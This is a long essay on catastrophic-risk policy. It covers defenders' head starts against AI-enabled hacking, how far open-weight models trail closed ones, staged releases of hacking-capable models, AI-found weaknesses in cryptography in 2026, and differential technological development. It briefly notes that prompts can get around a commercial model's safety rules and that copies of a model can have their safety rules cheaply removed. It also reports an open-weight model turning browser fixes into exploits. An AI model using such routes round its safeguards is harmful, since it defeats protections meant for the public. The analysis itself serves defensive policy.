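Pinker accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. He concludes that asking whether the world is "safer" overall is meaningless, because nobody can combine likelihood and destructiveness in a single number. He is right that nobody knows the number, but a government that divides its budget between preventing burglary and preventing pandemics is already weighing the two. Writing down the calculation at least shows which guesses the decision depends on.

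He also objects to planning for every catastrophe that people can imagine. Forecasters said that nuclear terrorism was very likely by 1990, then by 2000, 2005 and 2010. After each forecast failed, they could say "Just you wait!", so no evidence could prove them wrong. The money they want could also be spent on other things.

Philosophers call a more extreme version of this worry *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to torture a trillion people by magic if you refuse. If you decide by comparing expected harms, he can always name enough victims to make handing it over seem worthwhile, however unlikely the threat is. He can invent a larger number faster than anyone can find evidence about the probability.

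The objection has more force when the probability is so small that no evidence could distinguish it from one a thousand times smaller. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is much larger than that. It comes to about 8 per cent over a lifetime of 80 years, and people insure themselves against much less likely events.

To keep the two cases apart, we can ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs the invented country 20 units a year and would halve the chance of its disaster, which makes it worth buying if that chance is above 1 in 2,500. Experts who could never agree on an exact figure may still agree on whether the chance is above 1 in 2,500, but they would have no basis for judging whether it is above one in a trillion.

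Precautions can also cause disasters. Pinker gives the example of the Iraq War, which its supporters justified partly by the chance of a nuclear attack. It killed well over 100,000 people, and Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons. The worldwide surveillance Bostrom describes would bring some chance of a permanent tyranny, which has to be weighed against the attacks it might prevent. Cleaner indoor air is much easier to justify, because it would prevent some colds and flu every winter even if nobody ever released a germ.

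## Who gets a new capability first, and how long defenders have

The harm from a new tool depends on who gets it first as well as on which side it eventually favours. In the zero-day model with ten flaws, suppose the attacker and defender can each find two, and a new tool lets whoever has it find all ten. Once both sides have the tool, the attacker has no usable flaws left. The expected number of zero-days falls from 1.6 to zero as soon as the defender gets the tool, but if the attacker gets it first, the number rises to eight and stays there until the defender has it too.

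A *head start* is the time between when defenders get a capability and when it becomes widely available to attackers. It helps only if defenders can put their protection in place before that time runs out.

### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why AI tends to produce head starts. They treat an AI model's performance, *p*, as depending on the money its developer spends on computing, *i*:

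*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ is the amount of computing the money buys, and *f*ₐ is the performance that a good training method gets from that computing. Both functions rise over time because chips get cheaper and methods improve. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first.

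A dangerous capability appears first at a few rich companies, then at smaller ones, and finally among individuals. By then the leading companies have more advanced systems, which they may be able to use for defence. Pilz and colleagues call the time before the capability reaches malicious people the "critical period".

Their figures give a rough idea of how long it might last. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. If the cost of hacking ability fell as fast, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 21 months behind, and one with a thousandth about five years behind.

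The real delay can be much shorter, because most people never have to train a model themselves. If a well-funded developer releases an *open-weight* model, publishing the numbers that make it work, anyone can download it the same day and nobody can recall it. Someone could also steal a model, or use prompts to get around a commercial model's safety rules.

A head start can also help defenders less than expected. The developer may not notice what its model can do until the public has it. The leaders' advantage shrinks as models approach the best possible performance on a task, such as finding every flaw in a program, though a rich defender can still run more copies. Some dangerous tools also need little computing from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-3, a language model of the same period. Specialised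 biology programs like it may reach defenders and attackers at the same time.

### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models, which are available only through their developers.

AISI got a similar answer in the middle of the year with different tests. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February, and about as well on long simulated attacks as one from the previous November. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. The two estimates overlap, so we can't tell from them whether the gap has kept shrinking since.

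Open-weight models probably lag further behind the leading models in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI put the lag at four months in May. People with ordinary computers have to wait longer, since the largest open-weight models need expensive machines. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card caught up with the leading models within a year.

AISI found that the length of hacking operation AI can carry out doubles about every five months. If open-weight models improve at the same rate, a defender who is six or seven months ahead has a useful but not overwhelming advantage, with a model that can handle operations 2.3 to 2.6 times as long as the attacker's can.

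The companies that make the models give a similar timeline. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, a "limited window" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of them sell AI or security, but the independent estimates support their timeline.

Whether half a year is enough depends on the defence:

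| Defence | Time it takes | Against a head start of 6–7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a patch that already exists | Days to weeks | Fits easily |
| Developing and approving a vaccine | 326 days for Covid, with a target of 100 | Too slow at Covid's pace, in time at the target |
| Moving Britain's highest-priority systems to new encryption | Until the end of 2030 | About four years, far too slow |
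| Retiring the old encryption under US standards | Until after 2035 | About nine years, far too slow |

The comparison is rough outside software, because nobody has measured the lag for biology or codebreaking. The first row also makes defenders' position on patching look better than it is, because it leaves out the backlog.

Defenders have already lost some of their head starts. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox's developers publish their code, so anyone can see a fix for a while before it ships. The model succeeded for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack required only one click from the victim. Since anyone can download the model, Firefox's developers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

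### Giving defenders the strongest models first

A developer can deliberately create a head start through *staged release*, giving selected defenders a model, or its most dangerous abilities, before everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this in September with Astra. The company said the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities at first. Anthropic took a similar approach in April, giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public.

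Most of the visible results are repairs, such as those Bank of America's contractors made. The few hundred catalogue entries credited to Anthropic understate the number of flaws found, because flaws in companies' private systems never enter the catalogue. The number of attacks the repairs prevented is much harder to estimate, because exploitation still rose during 2026 and we can't observe how much it would have risen without the early access.

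Holding a model back works only until attackers get an equivalent elsewhere. If defenders receive a model in April and a rival publishes an equally good one in October, the head start lasts six months, even if the first developer never releases its own. By Epoch AI's estimate, the advantage from Mythos should have ended around October or November. It may have lasted a little longer, since AISI describes Mythos as one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and open-weight models may take longer than usual to match it.

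Early access probably helps most where help is least needed. Organisations without a large security team still have to wait for their suppliers' patches.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Encryption takes far longer to replace than a faulty program. Much of internet security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, a common method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a known number. A large quantum computer could solve both that problem and the one behind elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative. Nobody has built such a computer, but governments have been preparing to move to *post-quantum* methods, which rely on different problems.

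In 2026 AI became a second reason to move. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details without putting anyone at immediate risk. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers said this attack was impractical.

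Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to change their encryption faster, saying AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect cryptography already in use. Britain's NCSC confirmed the next day that the advice concerned a different discovery from the one in the papers Anthropic had just published. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) had linked the advice to those papers on the day it was issued.

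On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

#### Who knew, and what stayed secret

The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The United States told the UK's NCSC through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). At least one other company knew something, since *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying "we were briefed on something".

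Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries, and named no algorithms. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on common cryptography. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither company nor the government has said whether the weaknesses break any method completely or only make it less secure than assumed.

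The lack of detail caused cryptocurrency prices to plunge and rumours to spread, until a US official felt the need to tell reporters that "bank accounts are not being drained". Careful readers may also have learned from the warnings where to look for an attack. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda compared the methods the NSA wanted operators to list with those it still allowed, and concluded that the smaller elliptic curves were probably broken or badly weakened. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already preferred the methods it still allows.

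Secrecy probably won't last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third developer could too, and in the words of the joint statement, "American labs are not the only research labs".

#### Which deadlines moved

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish the change to their own systems in several years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Britain kept its timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to be done by the end of 2030, but Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the deadlines "aren't optional".

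Most of the American deadlines were set before the discovery. An executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and a rule already required new national-security purchases to use post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027. In October NIST, the US standards institute, had published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the plan says federal agencies should change how they agree on secret keys by 2030 and how they sign documents by 2031, and NIST will disallow the old methods for everyone after 2035.

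Switching late cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it once they have the means. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Information is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long it must stay secret, *y* is how long the switch takes, and *z* is how long it will be before an attacker can break the old method. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, its switch takes four years and the attack arrives in six. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 14, but an attacker who kept a copy can read it from year 6.

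Timing has helped defenders in one way, because replacement methods existed before the weaknesses came to light. Whitehouse says about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. In July Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing them and could still drop a weak candidate. Green's exception was the possibility that AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems behind encryption at once. The November attack on the new standards did not go that far, but Anthropic said it left the company somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the long run. That is why security specialists now want systems that let operators replace the encryption again without an outage.

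People with up-to-date phones and browsers will get the new encryption automatically. Military and industrial equipment will be harder to protect, since its owners may have to keep it running for decades. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, so for now the danger to this equipment comes mainly from foreign governments.

### Whether faster progress shortens the danger

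Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* (2013) against slowing technology down to give defenders the extra time they often need. He accepted that progress would bring closer the day when somebody could design a dangerous synthetic disease. But it would also bring closer the tools and wealth to manage one, so the world would spend less time facing the danger without a remedy. He added that progress might improve mental health and so reduce the number of people who want to cause a disaster. He also expected many of the worst risks to be ones nobody has imagined yet, and thought general wealth and knowledge were the only preparation for them.

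Like Tabarrok's argument about antidotes, this works best when the remedy comes from research. Faster progress can even lengthen the danger if the remedy takes a fixed number of years. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away at today's pace, and compare a remedy that needs 20 years of research with one that needs 12 years of construction and negotiation:

| Remedy | Pace of progress | Danger arrives | Remedy ready | Years exposed |
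|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Today's | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 |
| Research | Doubled | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 |
| Construction and negotiation | Today's | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 |
| Construction and negotiation | Doubled | Year 5 | Year 12 | 7 |

Doubling the pace halves the exposure in the first case and more than triples it in the second. (Karnofsky was discussing much smaller changes of pace, but the direction is the same.)

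Karnofsky acknowledged that slower development could be safer if people had identified a risk in advance and had a promising plan that needed time to carry out, though he knew of no compelling example. His claim was also about progress in general, and he accepted that particular technologies could raise the total risk.

Encryption now looks like the example he lacked. Cryptographers identified the danger decades ago and NIST published the first replacement standards in 2024, but changing the equipment is slow and unfinished. If AI had become good at this kind of mathematics a few years later, more of that work would have been done. This is only one case, though, and a hostile government could have found the weaknesses at any point.

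In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik objects to faster growth for a different reason. He agrees that a richer world is probably wiser, but asks whether the same amount of growth brings more wisdom when it happens slowly. He argues that if people in the Middle Ages had rapidly come close to building advanced AI, they would have handled it worse than people who had several more centuries to develop institutions and ideas.

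Tomasik is unsure about the conclusion. A long wait could include another cold war, and slower growth might cause conflicts that speed up weapons research. He also warns that a slowdown only among careful people could make things worse by leaving careless people ahead. His uncertainty seems right to me, since both sides argue from analogy and nobody has measured how the speed of growth affects wisdom.

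### Choosing which technologies come first

Karnofsky and Tomasik agree that the kind of progress matters, and the kind is easier to influence than the speed of the whole economy. Bostrom has argued since 2002 for differential technological development, the policy of getting protective technologies before dangerous ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he conjectures that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible. Trying to prevent one for good is therefore usually hopeless, and it is more realistic to aim to develop the protection first, such as a vaccine before the disease.

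Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay. He wants faster work on technologies that make defence easier, such as cleaner indoor air and software that programmers can prove correct. His main difference from Bostrom, who considers worldwide surveillance, is that he fears concentrated power more. He prefers protection that people can use without an authority deciding who deserves it, such as an air filter that protects everybody in the room. Staged release fits this ideal less well, because a company has to choose which defenders to trust.

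Both proposals require someone to decide which technologies are protective, and many are hard to classify. A program that finds flaws helps whoever runs it, and a fortification can make war less likely in one case and more likely in another. The cryptographic research of 2026 was a search for attacks, which the companies defend as the normal way to test a code. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies would lose business if governments restricted such work, but the argument is sound where adversaries have comparable models. It is weaker if the most advanced labs are far ahead, because the limited time defenders have to prepare may then begin with those labs' own discoveries.

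### Preparing for the end of the head start

Controls on AI models get weaker as more people become able to build the models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule aimed at a fixed level of ability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps private citizens. Anyone who has a copy of a model can also cheaply remove its built-in safety rules. Blocking dangerous questions about viruses can block a medical student's questions too.

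They therefore recommend *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm a capability does once people have it. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to the stage at which it acts. For example, if a gang might use AI to write tailored emails and break into a weapons manufacturer, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and limit how many of them can open sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are worth less to a foreign buyer (remedy).

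Remedies suit harms that somebody can undo. A bank can refund a fraud victim, and a power company can keep spare equipment for use after an attack. Much less can be done once a contagious disease has spread, so biosecurity depends almost entirely on avoidance and defence. Pilz and colleagues argue that even a much better AI model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped to design, and they want governments to be ready to restrict such capabilities before they spread.

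Restricting something everywhere takes agreement between countries. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) argues that even solving the AI control problem would only be "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination, though he still considers a solution very valuable. How much the delay helps depends on how governments use it. If AI stays under control for a decade, they could use that time to agree on how to handle the next destructive technology, possibly with AI's help, or they could have an arms race instead.

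*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* objects that defensive technology cannot replace diplomacy and institutions, an objection that also rests on the need for agreement. The cryptography case gives it some support. Britain learned of the weakness through its decades-old intelligence partnership with the United States, and no software could have built that trust within a six-month head start.

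The objection is strongest when the potential attacker is a state, because states have something to lose and can bargain. Nobody can negotiate with a lone attacker they don't know about. Treaties can still make it harder for such a person to get materials, for instance by requiring DNA suppliers in every country to screen orders. But these treaties usually take years to negotiate, so governments would have to start before anyone knows which capability will spread next.
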